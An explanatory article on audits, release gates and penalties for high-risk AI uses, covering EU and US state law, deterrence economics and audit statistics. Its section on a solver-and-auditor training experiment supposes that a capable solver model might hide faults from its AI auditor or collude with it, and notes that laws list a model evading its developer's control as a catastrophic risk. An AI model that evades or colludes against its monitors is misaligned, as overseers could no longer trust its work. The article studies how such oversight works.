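# Audits, Release Gates and Penalties for High-Risk Uses of AI

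## What audits, gates and penalties are, and which AI uses they cover

Audits, release gates and penalties are the main tools that public authorities, and sometimes companies, use to hold risky uses of artificial intelligence (AI) to agreed rules. In an audit, someone who did not do the work examines an AI system, its outputs or the company behind it against a stated rule. A release gate is a condition that a developer must meet before a model or system goes into use. A penalty is a consequence for breaking a rule, most often a fine and sometimes an order to correct the product. An access restriction, which is closely related to a release gate, limits who may use a capability, or which requests and outputs are allowed while the system is running.

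Audits, release gates and penalties are not new. Accountants audit firms, drug regulators hold medicines back until trials are complete, and tax offices fine people who under-report. Laws that apply these tools specifically to AI are recent. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 and amended it two years later. California, New York and Illinois passed laws in 2025 and 2026 on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written before any of these laws, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assessed four proposals for the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They thought that no agency had the position or the resources to audit AI, and that the success of audits by outside firms would depend on the auditors' independence and accuracy, which are hard to ensure. Illinois nonetheless now requires independent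 audits by outside firms, and is the only one of the three states to do so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### One loan system, from release to fine

For example, a bank might buy a scoring system from a software company and use it to decide who gets a loan. The software company is the developer and the bank is the deployer. In EU law, the developer is called the "provider", as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The rule in this example is that applicants who are equally likely to repay must have an equal chance of approval, whatever their ethnicity.

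Before the software company may sell the system, it must pass the gate by running the system on old loans with known outcomes and showing that the scores meet the rule. Once the bank starts using the system, access restrictions apply. Only trained loan officers can open it, and the bank must hold any score based on incomplete income data until an officer has read the file. A year later, an outside auditor samples the bank's decisions and finds that applicants from one district, most of them from a minority, were refused more often than their repayment records justify. The regulator then fines the bank, the software company, or both.

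That order is typical but not fixed. An auditor can also work before release, and the audit report then serves as evidence for passing the gate. The categories also overlap in law, as Guha and colleagues noted. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This disclosure duty is in effect a gate, but one that is easy to pass, because the items the statute lists are the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and none of them concerns how the model behaves.

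Gates and penalties have opposite weaknesses. A gate can prevent harm, but it relies on tests done before the system is used on real applicants, and it delays sound systems as well as faulty ones. A penalty is based on what happened in use, but by then some people have already been wrongly denied loans, and the threat of a fine deters the bank only if the bank took it seriously beforehand.

### What an auditor examines, and who pays

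In the loan case an auditor could examine four different things:

- **A single output.** The auditor takes one applicant's score and checks it against the file. This can show that the score rests on a wrong income figure.
- **A deployed system.** Here the auditor examines the scoring tool as this bank runs it, with the bank's own data, cut-off and staff. Discrimination usually becomes visible only at this level, because each refusal may look defensible while ten thousand of them form a pattern.
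- **A model.** The scoring tool may run on a general language model that a third company trained. An auditor can test that model for what it is able to do across many uses, but the model by itself has no cut-off and no applicants.
- **An organisation.** The auditor asks whether the company follows its procedures and whether anyone senior answers for them.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. A system can use a sound model with a badly chosen cut-off, and a company can have all the right procedures while its product gives wrong scores.

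Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a yearly audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's safety and transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. One of those duties is to follow a "frontier AI framework", the developer's own published protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore measures the developer partly against its own commitments, and a developer that commits to less will find it easier to pass.

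A law can penalise the developer, the deployer or the auditor. The choice matters because each controls a different part of the outcome. The software company chose the training data, the bank set the cut-off, and the auditor may have missed the fault. EU law can penalise both developer and deployer, on different grounds. For example, the amendments of July 2026, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. A developer breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so a company that uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work does not break the ban.

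The state frontier AI laws penalize developers. Auditors carry less legal risk, at least in Illinois. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) lists penalties for failures by developers, including failure to obtain an audit, but none for an auditor who does the job badly. The lead auditor must still sign the report and certify its results.

### The chance that a violator pays

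Between a violation and a penalty lie three steps, and each can fail. An audit has to take place, the auditor has to find the violation, and an authority has to impose a sanction. If audits are the only way in which violations come to light, the probability that a violator pays is a product:

P(penalty) = P(audit) × P(found, given an audit) × P(sanction, given that it was found)

The detection probability is the audit rate multiplied by the audit's sensitivity. Multiplying that probability by the size of the penalty gives the expected penalty, which a violator who thinks in averages would weigh against the gain from breaking the rule.

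Some invented figures show how quickly the product shrinks. Suppose the regulator audits one bank in five each year, auditors find 60% of the violations at the banks they audit, and half of the violations found end in a fine. Then P(penalty) = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, and a fine of $1 million amounts to an expected penalty of $60,000 for a year's violation. Auditing every bank every year would raise the probability only to 0.3, because the other two factors would not change. High sensitivity is also of little use by itself. An auditor who declared every bank in breach would miss no violations, but would also mark every compliant bank as a violator, which is a false positive.

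The last factor is easy to forget, but a proven violation does not necessarily lead to a fine. In cases that fall to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the AI Act, a company under investigation can offer commitments to comply. The office may make these binding and declare no further grounds for action. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the frontier AI law, and a false statement about risk is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the California law, including both provisions.

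Complaints and developers' own reports can also reveal violations without an audit. A refused applicant can complain, but normally sees only one decision and not the pattern. Developers may have to report on themselves. California gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe one has occurred, and all three states cut the time to 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports reveal harm more readily than rule-breaking, because a developer that skips its own safety tests without causing harm has no incident to report. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine its outputs, counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

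Employees may know that a developer has skipped tests. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must keep an anonymous channel for such reports. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

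These routes raise the detection probability. If they expose a violation with probability r, independently of any audit, the chance that at least one route succeeds is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − audit rate × sensitivity) × (1 − r)

With the figures above and r = 0.1, detection rises from 12% to about 21%, and the chance of a penalty from 6% to about 10%. Assuming independence tends to overstate detection, because a company that hides a fault well enough to fool its auditor has probably hidden it from most of its staff too. However, a tip can also prompt an audit that would not otherwise have happened, which makes detection more likely.

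### Two legal meanings of "high risk"

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of the model's size. Annex III of the act lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A small machine-learning model that scores loan applicants falls under Annex III, as does a large language model that does the same job.

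The act mostly covers AI for medical care by another route, through product safety law. This route applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product already needs an outside safety check. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices, toys and lifts among these products. The 2026 amendments tightened the definition of "safety component", which now depends on the purpose the developer states for the system. AI meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety counts, while AI meant to assist users or make a service more efficient does not.

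As of December 2026, neither group of high-risk duties applies. The whole act was originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union has moved the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards for checking systems. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

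A transitional rule may matter more to the bank than the new date. A high-risk system already on the market before the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A bank that buys its scoring tool in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

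The three US states define risk by the model and the scale of possible harm. Their statutes define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes harms such as the unfair refusal of a hundred thousand loans, however large the losses.

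Two thresholds decide which companies are covered. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have the heavier duties, such as writing and following a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but California and New York impose civil penalties for failing to do so only on large ones.

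Compute and revenue thresholds let a company work out in advance whether the law will apply to it. But they are only proxies for danger, and the California legislature's findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

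New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's act was signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit duty doesn't begin until 2028.

The bank falls outside all three laws if it only uses a model that another company trained, even a frontier model. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most other state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Those are the ones a lender in the United States has to watch.

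## How the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty deter

Economists have developed a theory of enforcement that compares the expected penalty for a violation with the gain from it, starting from an essay Gary Becker first published in 1968. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. On this account, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

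### Becker's condition

Let g be the gain from a violation, a the audit rate, s the sensitivity of the audit and F the penalty. Assume for now that violations come to light only through audits, that every violation an auditor finds leads to the penalty, and that the company cares only about averages. A violation then brings in g for certain and costs F with probability a × s, so the company expects to end up with g − a × s × F. Compliance leaves it with zero. The violation stops paying when

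a × s × F ≥ g, which is the same as a ≥ g / (s × F)

Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping required safety tests, and an audit finds the omission half the time. If the penalty is $20 million, the audit rate has to be at least 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%, for the expected penalty to match the savings. If the penalty is $1 million, the required rate is 400%, which no regulator can deliver. Even if the developer were audited every year and the audit always found the omission, the penalty would take back only half of the savings.

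| Penalty | Audit rate needed if audits find 50% of violations | Audit rate needed if audits find 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| $4 million | 100% | 56% |
| $20 million | 20% | 11% |
| $100 million | 4% | 2.2% |

Better audits can therefore replace more frequent ones, but a regulator first has to estimate s, which is a separate statistical problem.

If only half of the violations found end in a fine, as in the loan example, the required audit rate for a $20 million fine doubles to 40%. Tips reduce the need for audits. At $20 million, the developer needs to face only a 10% chance of paying, so a 10% chance that an employee reports the missing tests would be enough without any audits, provided that a fine always followed. Becker converted every kind of punishment into its money equivalent, so F can include lost contracts or an order to withdraw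 the product as well as the fine.

Becker worked with utility, meaning how much a sum is worth to the person who gains or loses it. An offender with income Y from the offence has an expected utility of p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where U is utility, p is the probability of conviction and f is the punishment. If utility is just money, this reduces to Y − p × f, and doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the punishment. But doubling the punishment has more effect on someone who dislikes risk, and doubling the probability has more effect on someone who likes it. Judges have often held that certainty deters more than severity, and Becker pointed out that in his theory this is true only of offenders who like risk. The data he cited mostly fitted the judges' view, but they covered seven felonies in the United States and are a weak basis for predicting how software companies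 behave.

### Why rare audits with huge fines don't solve the problem

Since only the product of probability and penalty enters the condition, a regulator could save money by doing fewer audits and raising the fine. In the example, a fine of $2 billion would allow it to audit one developer in 500. Becker recognized that, in his model, if offenders are neutral towards risk, society loses least by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the punishment to match, because catching people uses up resources and a fine only transfers money. He thought the same reasoning might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

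The most obvious obstacle is that a company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets fall short of what they may owe. An injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In Becker's condition, F therefore has to give way to the smaller of the fine and the company's assets, A:

a ≥ g / (s × min(F, A))

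A start-up with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million to a $20 million fine, so the audit rate needed to deter it rises from 20% to 80%. No audit rate deters a start-up with less than $4 million. Raising the fine to $2 billion changes neither result.

Shavell studied liability for accidents and found that a firm with few assets takes too little care and also takes on activities that it should avoid. He gave the example of an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. A fine for skipping tests resembles the negligence rule, since a developer that runs the tests doesn't owe the fine. Large frontier developers can presumably pay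 a $20 million fine but may not be able to pay for a catastrophe, so it matters a great deal whether they are penalized for breaking the rule or for the eventual harm.

Shavell went through several remedies and found a drawback in each:

- **Compulsory liability insurance** makes a firm pay, through its premium, for the losses it can be expected to cause. If insurers can see how careful the firm is, it will take proper care. If they can't, a fully insured firm has no reason to take any.
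- **Minimum assets** keep out firms that couldn't pay, but also some that should be allowed in. A chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars with so low a probability that the expected loss is only $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude operators who would willingly pay that $100,000.
- **Liability for parent companies or owners** helps if they have assets of their own at stake and can control what the firm does.
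- **Safety rules that apply before the activity starts** don't depend on the firm's wealth. However, a firm that follows the rules still doesn't bear the expected losses from its activity, so it may take on too much of it.
- **Criminal liability** can reach people who have no money to lose, but imprisonment is costly for society.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reexamined these two requirements and found largely the same drawbacks. Release gates are a type of safety rule, and the case for them is strongest where a developer could cause far more harm than it could pay for.

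Wrongful penalties are another reason for restraint. Suppose that an audit marks a compliant company as a violator with probability φ. Compliance then no longer guarantees safety from the fine, and what deters is the difference between the two risks:

a × (s − φ) × F ≥ g

With φ = 0.1, the required audit rate in the example rises from 20% to 25%. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, made this point about criminal courts, arguing that convicting innocent people encourages crime because staying innocent then gives less protection. Such convictions also use up resources and reduce public confidence in the system.

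Replacing frequent audits with rare audits and huge fines doesn't change a compliant developer's expected loss from wrongful fines, but it makes the worst outcome much worse. With a $20 million fine and a 25% audit rate, the developer has a 2.5% chance of a wrongful fine, for an expected loss of $500,000. With a $2 billion fine and a 0.25% audit rate, the expected loss is still $500,000, but it comes from a 1-in-4,000 chance of ruin. Companies and their owners may strongly dislike that risk. The same concern applies to people who did break the rule. According to *law, public enforcement of* (2008) in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, when people dislike risk, a state can keep deterrence constant with a larger fine and a lower probability, but the extra risk harms them, and that harm can outweigh the savings on enforcement.

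Very large fines can also seem out of proportion. *The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2024) adds fairness to the standard model and compares the best overall sanction with those that would be ideal for deterrence alone and for fairness alone. If people think it unfair to fine a company $2 billion over a missing test report, that unfairness counts against the fine, and the largest possible fine is no longer automatically the best. Becker also noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. If doubling a fine halves the chance that an authority will impose it, the expected penalty stays the same.

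A penalty should give a violator a reason not to do something worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He concluded that penalties and the chance of detection must both rise with the seriousness of the offence, but penalties can't rise if the smallest offences already carry the maximum.

The same problem arises when one fine covers a whole series of violations. Suppose our developer makes ten releases, each with a 10% chance of detection, and the law allows a single $20 million fine for all of them. If the developer skips the tests for one release, the expected fine equals the $2 million it saves. If it skips them for all ten, it saves $20 million, but the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so the expected fine is only about $13 million. A separate fine for each release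 would remove that advantage.

### Auditors who commit to a rate and auditors who don't

An agency with a limited budget decides each year how much to audit. Stigler stressed that such an agency needs incentives as well as a mandate. He cited the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal year 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to check fur and textile labels and settled 213 cases. In his view, the agency had no criterion for judging whether that was the right amount of enforcement.

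Game theorists model the agency's choice as an inspection game. A company decides whether to violate the rules and an auditor decides whether to audit, each without knowing the other's decision. Let c be the auditor's cost of an audit and b the auditor's benefit from finding a violation, such as a better reputation or a share of the fine. If a fraction v of companies violate the rules, the auditor expects a net benefit of v × s × b − c from each audit. Assume that the certainty of an audit would deter the company (s × F > g) and that auditing a known violator is worth the cost (s × b > c).

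Neither side can then settle on a fixed choice. If the auditor always audited, no company would violate the rules, and the auditor would stop because it was spending money and finding nothing. Every company would then violate the rules, making audits worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

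The company is indifferent when a × s × F = g, and the auditor when v × s × b = c. Solving for the two rates gives

a* = g / (s × F)

v* = c / (s × b)

The penalty F doesn't appear in the formula for the violation rate. With the earlier figures (g = $2 million, s = 0.5 and F = $20 million), an audit that costs $100,000 and a finding worth $1 million to the auditor, the audit rate and the violation rate are both 20%. Doubling the fine to $40 million lowers the audit rate to 10% but leaves the violation rate at 20%. When the fine goes up, companies at first violate less. Audits then find fewer violations, so the auditor cuts back until violating is as attractive as it was before. *Penalty has no impact on crime*, a 1990 article by the political scientist George Tsebelis, takes its title from this paradox.

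The violation rate, v*, depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. If a finding is worth $2 million to the auditor instead of $1 million, v* falls from 20% to 10%, while the audit rate stays at 20%. Cheaper audits also lower v* without changing the audit rate. Audits that are more likely to detect a violation lower both rates.

The result changes if the authority can commit to an audit rate and companies believe the commitment. With the original $20 million fine, a rate just above 20% makes violation unprofitable, and v falls to zero. The authority carries out about as many audits as in the mixed equilibrium, but companies no longer violate because they know the audits will continue even when they find nothing. Doubling the fine is now useful because it lets the authority halve its audits without any extra violations.

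Keeping such a promise is hard, because a programme that deters every violation produces no findings and looks like a waste of money at the next budget. A statute can help by fixing the audit rate. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, which sets the rate at 100% whatever earlier audits found. But a statute can't fix sensitivity in the same way. An auditor who expects a clean result has little reason to look hard, so the inspection game can start again, with the auditor's effort in place of the audit rate.

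It is unclear how far the paradox applies to real regulators. It arises only if the auditor notices that violations have become rarer and audits less, and companies notice the change. An agency that fixes its audit plan for several years, or audits on a schedule set by law, is closer to Becker's model, in which larger penalties deter violations.

### Audits that depend on what a company reports

An authority can also make its audits more effective by targeting particular reports. Robert Townsend's 1979 article on "costly state verification" dealt with an investor who can learn a borrower's true earnings only by paying for an audit. In the contract he derived, the investor audits when the borrower reports earnings too low to repay in full, and otherwise accepts the repayment without an audit. Ten years later, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that auditing such low reports at random can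 be better than auditing all of them.

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) extended this work to large groups of applicants, such as people claiming benefits or seeking loans. In their model, the authority announces an audit probability for each possible report, and applicants then choose what to report. If several outcomes are consistent with the announced probabilities, the authority plans for the worst of them.

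In their simplest case there are two types of applicant, low and high, in equal numbers. A low report brings a payment of 1 and a high report a payment of 2. The penalty for a false high report is 4. No one gains by falsely claiming to be low, so the authority never audits low reports. A low applicant gets 1 by telling the truth. Lying brings 2, minus the penalty of 4 with audit probability p. Honesty is at least as good when

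1 ≥ 2 − 4p, which means p ≥ 1/4

Low applicants all lie if the audit probability is below 1/4 and all report truthfully if it is above 1/4. At exactly 1/4 they are indifferent, so any mixture of honest and false reports is possible. The authority's payoff, which in this example includes a cost of 1 per audit, is close to 1.875 just above 1/4 but could be as low as 0.25 at exactly 1/4. A cautious authority therefore audits slightly more often than the formula requires.

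If everyone is truthful, half of the reports are high, so auditing a quarter of the high reports means auditing one applicant in eight. An authority that ignored the reports and audited a quarter of all applicants would pay for twice as many audits without deterring any more lies.

The authority still needs capacity for more audits than it would carry out if everyone reported truthfully. Das and colleagues also analysed a fixed audit budget, and by their formula the critical budget in this example is a quarter of all applicants. With 1,000 applicants, truthful reporting would lead to about 125 audits. But if the authority can carry out only 200 and all 1,000 applicants claim to be high, each faces a 20% chance of being audited, and lying is worthwhile. Mass lying is then an equilibrium, whatever audit policy the authority has announced. Ruling it out takes a budget of more than 250 audits,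 about half of which would go unused if everyone reported truthfully.

Because the authority in this model commits in advance, the penalty paradox disappears. Das and colleagues proved that a larger penalty can never leave the authority worse off. If the penalty doubles from 4 to 8, the authority can halve the audit probability from 1/4 to 1/8. The expected penalty stays the same, so applicants behave as before, and the authority spends less on audits. Das and colleagues also found that when nearly all applicants are of the high type, letting the few low types lie can cost the authority less than deterring them, which would require auditing many honest high reports.

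For AI, the "payment" in the model might be a lighter set of duties. Because the amended AI Act relies partly on the purpose a developer states, a developer can gain by describing a safety function as a convenience but gains nothing by describing a convenience as a safety function. The model therefore suggests aiming audits at developers that claim the lighter category. Licence menus rely on a similar idea, with a choice of terms in place of the report.

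The model makes deterrence look easier than it would be in practice, because it assumes that an audit always reveals a false report and that the authority knows how much each type stands to gain. If audits catch only half of the false reports they examine, the threshold in the example rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Das and colleagues list imperfect verification among the problems they haven't solved.

### An experiment with a solver and an auditor model

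The inspection game can also describe two AI models, one that does a task and one that checks the work. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), Agarwal, Lin and colleagues trained such a pair on programming problems. When they say a reward "deters" a behaviour, they mean only that training makes the behaviour less likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

Their "solver" earns r_A if its answer passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M if an audit finds it wrong. It also gets some extra benefit Ω from a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour plausible guesses over an admission of ignorance. The "auditor" earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, and pays r_audit for every audit and r_fp for auditing a good answer. In the mixed equilibrium the two rates are

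share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The second formula is Becker's condition written as an equality, with Ω as the gain and r_A − r_M as the penalty. A harsher penalty for the solver reduces the audit rate but doesn't change the share of good answers, which depends only on the auditor's rewards. In Agarwal and colleagues' version with unreliable verdicts, the audit rate has to be higher by a factor that includes the same difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate as in the case of wrongful penalties.

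They also showed that this equilibrium is generally not stable when both models learn gradually, so the pair may not settle there. Even if it did, some answers would still be bad. They therefore changed the rewards during training. After each round, a controller program used Thompson sampling to choose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. This method draws a random score for each set, based on recent results, and picks the set with the highest score. The scores vary more for sets it has rarely tried.

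Both models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor read the problem and the program, and either wrote one test that it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. The researchers then ran reference tests to determine whether the program was correct. To guide the controller, they gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let pass, 0.5 for a faulty one it caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a fault it missed.

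The researchers compared the result with three baselines. In the first, they trained only the solver, for the same total number of training steps. In the other two, they trained both models with fixed rewards. One used a simple score for right and wrong answers, and the other used the default set of rewards from which they had built the controller's eight options.

The main measure was the "hallucination" rate, the share of all attempts and abstentions in which the solver submitted a wrong program. On 200 problems held back from training, with eight samples each, adaptive rewards cut this rate from 61.9% to 28.6%. The baselines ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the adaptive result was 52% lower than the best of them. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the rate was 56.75% with adaptive rewards, 32% lower than the 84% with the simple fixed reward.

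Much of the improvement came because the adaptively trained solver often declined to answer, which avoided mistakes on hard problems. When it answered on LiveCodeBench, it was right more often than any of the alternatives. But it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained with the simple fixed reward, and by the researchers' own table of values it did worse than the original, untrained model. The researchers attribute this to the new problems differing in difficulty, so that the balance between answering and abstaining no longer suited them. The auditor didn't get better at detection either, as its catches fell during training.

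The experiment shows little more than that, in a small system, the choice of rewards can change how a solver and an auditor behave together, and that a reasonable-looking fixed reward can fail to do so. Each method had a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference. Programs also come with tests that settle whether they work, which most high-risk uses of AI lack. A 7-billion-parameter model is small by 2026 standards, and a more capable solver might learn to write faults that its auditor can't find, or to collude with the auditor. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

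Agarwal and colleagues also proposed, but didn't test, a safeguard against an auditor that stops looking for faults. A judge, such as a human reviewer, would examine every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The auditor would lose reward for any fault the random review exposed, so it would take a risk by staying silent. This commits the judge to a minimum audit rate, and Becker's condition still applies to it. If the auditor flags nothing, and the judge reviews 5% of answers and finds 80% of the faults in them with no false positives, a bad answer has a 4% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to be at least 25 times the solver's gain from it.

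## How the probability of detection is estimated

The audit rate needed to deter a violation depends on sensitivity, the chance that an audit finds a violation when there is one. A regulator can count its own audits but has no record of the violations they missed, so it has to infer sensitivity from indirect evidence, such as how auditors perform on cases with known answers.

### How many outputs to examine

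Suppose that a share q of a system's outputs break the rule, and that an auditor draws n outputs at random and recognises every violation among them. Each output is clean with probability 1 − q, so all n are clean with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

An audit of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of detecting a violation if the system breaks the rule once in a hundred outputs, but only a 26% chance if it does so once in a thousand. The probability of detection therefore depends on how often the system breaks the rule as well as on the auditor's skill.

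The same formula gives an upper bound on the violation rate when a sample contains no violations. Setting (1 − q)^n to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an auditor checks 3,000 outputs and finds no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%, since at any higher rate a sample of that size would contain no violations less than 5% of the time.

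If the reviewer catches only a share h of the violations in the sample, h × q replaces q. A reviewer who catches half of them needs to check about twice as many outputs for the same probability of detection.

| True violation rate | Chance that 300 outputs reveal a violation | Outputs needed for a 95% chance | Outputs needed if the reviewer catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 598 |
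| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

These figures hold only if the test cases are independent samples from real use. If the developer supplies the test cases, a clean result applies only to those cases.

Finding discrimination, as in the loan example, takes a different calculation, because the auditor has to compare approval rates among applicants who are equally likely to repay. If the true rates in two groups are p₁ and p₂, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants an 80% chance of finding the difference needs about

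n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

applicants in each group. That is about 385 per group for approval rates of 60% and 50%, but about 9,800 for rates of 52% and 50%, and a small lender may never have that many. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) draws attention to the parallel between auditing and hypothesis testing, including the question of who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator treats "no significant difference" as proof of compliance, small lenders will pass almost whatever they do.

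### Sampling risky cases more heavily

Auditors can find more violations for the same effort by looking where they expect them. The raw violation rate in such a sample is higher than the rate across all decisions, so auditors correct it by weighting each violation by the number of decisions it represents. Suppose the bank made 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 used incomplete income data. The auditor reviews 300 of those 1,000 and finds 30 violations, then reviews 100 of the other 9,000 and finds one. The raw rate is 31 in 400, or about 8%. But each violation in the risky group represents 1,000/300, or about 3.3, decisions, and the one in the ordinary group represents 90. The weighted total is 100 + 90 = 190 violations, a rate of 1.9%.

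Nearly half of that estimate comes from a single violation the auditor found in the ordinary group. Without it, the estimate would have been 1%, and with a second it would have been 2.8%. The auditor therefore needs a decent sample of ordinary cases, even if they look dull.

A similar method works for a single request to a language model, which can get thousands of safe answers before a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was asked 10,000 times.

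Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An auditor who can only send requests to a model can't use this technique, because it requires access to the model's internals.

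### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also raise false alarms. If a reviewer catches a share h of violations and wrongly flags a share φ of compliant outputs, the share of outputs flagged, x, will be

x = h × q + φ × (1 − q)

Solving for the true violation rate gives

q = (x − φ) / (h − φ)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. If a reviewer with h = 80% and φ = 5% flags 8% of outputs, the true rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. False alarms make up 4.8 of the 8 percentage points, so 60% of the flags are wrong.

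Correcting for a judge's errors matters most when violations are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge matched an estimated 87.1% of the pairs that did make the same criticism and wrongly matched 3.2% of the pairs that differed. With those error rates, the correction hardly changes a raw figure of 20% but lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2%.

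To use the formula, an auditor needs a calibration set, a batch of cases whose true status humans have established. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the calibration set and the main sample. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. It accepts 30% of all answers, so the corrected estimate is that none of them are correct. Even with unlimited test answers, humans must label about 200 calibration cases to make the interval around that estimate narrower than 10 percentage points.

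Small calibration sets can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated its judge's false-positive rate on one film catalogue from three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for a task, and its judge flagged too many violations. It reports the uncorrected violation rate as the main result and the corrected rate as a check, which is sensible when the judge's error rates are uncertain.

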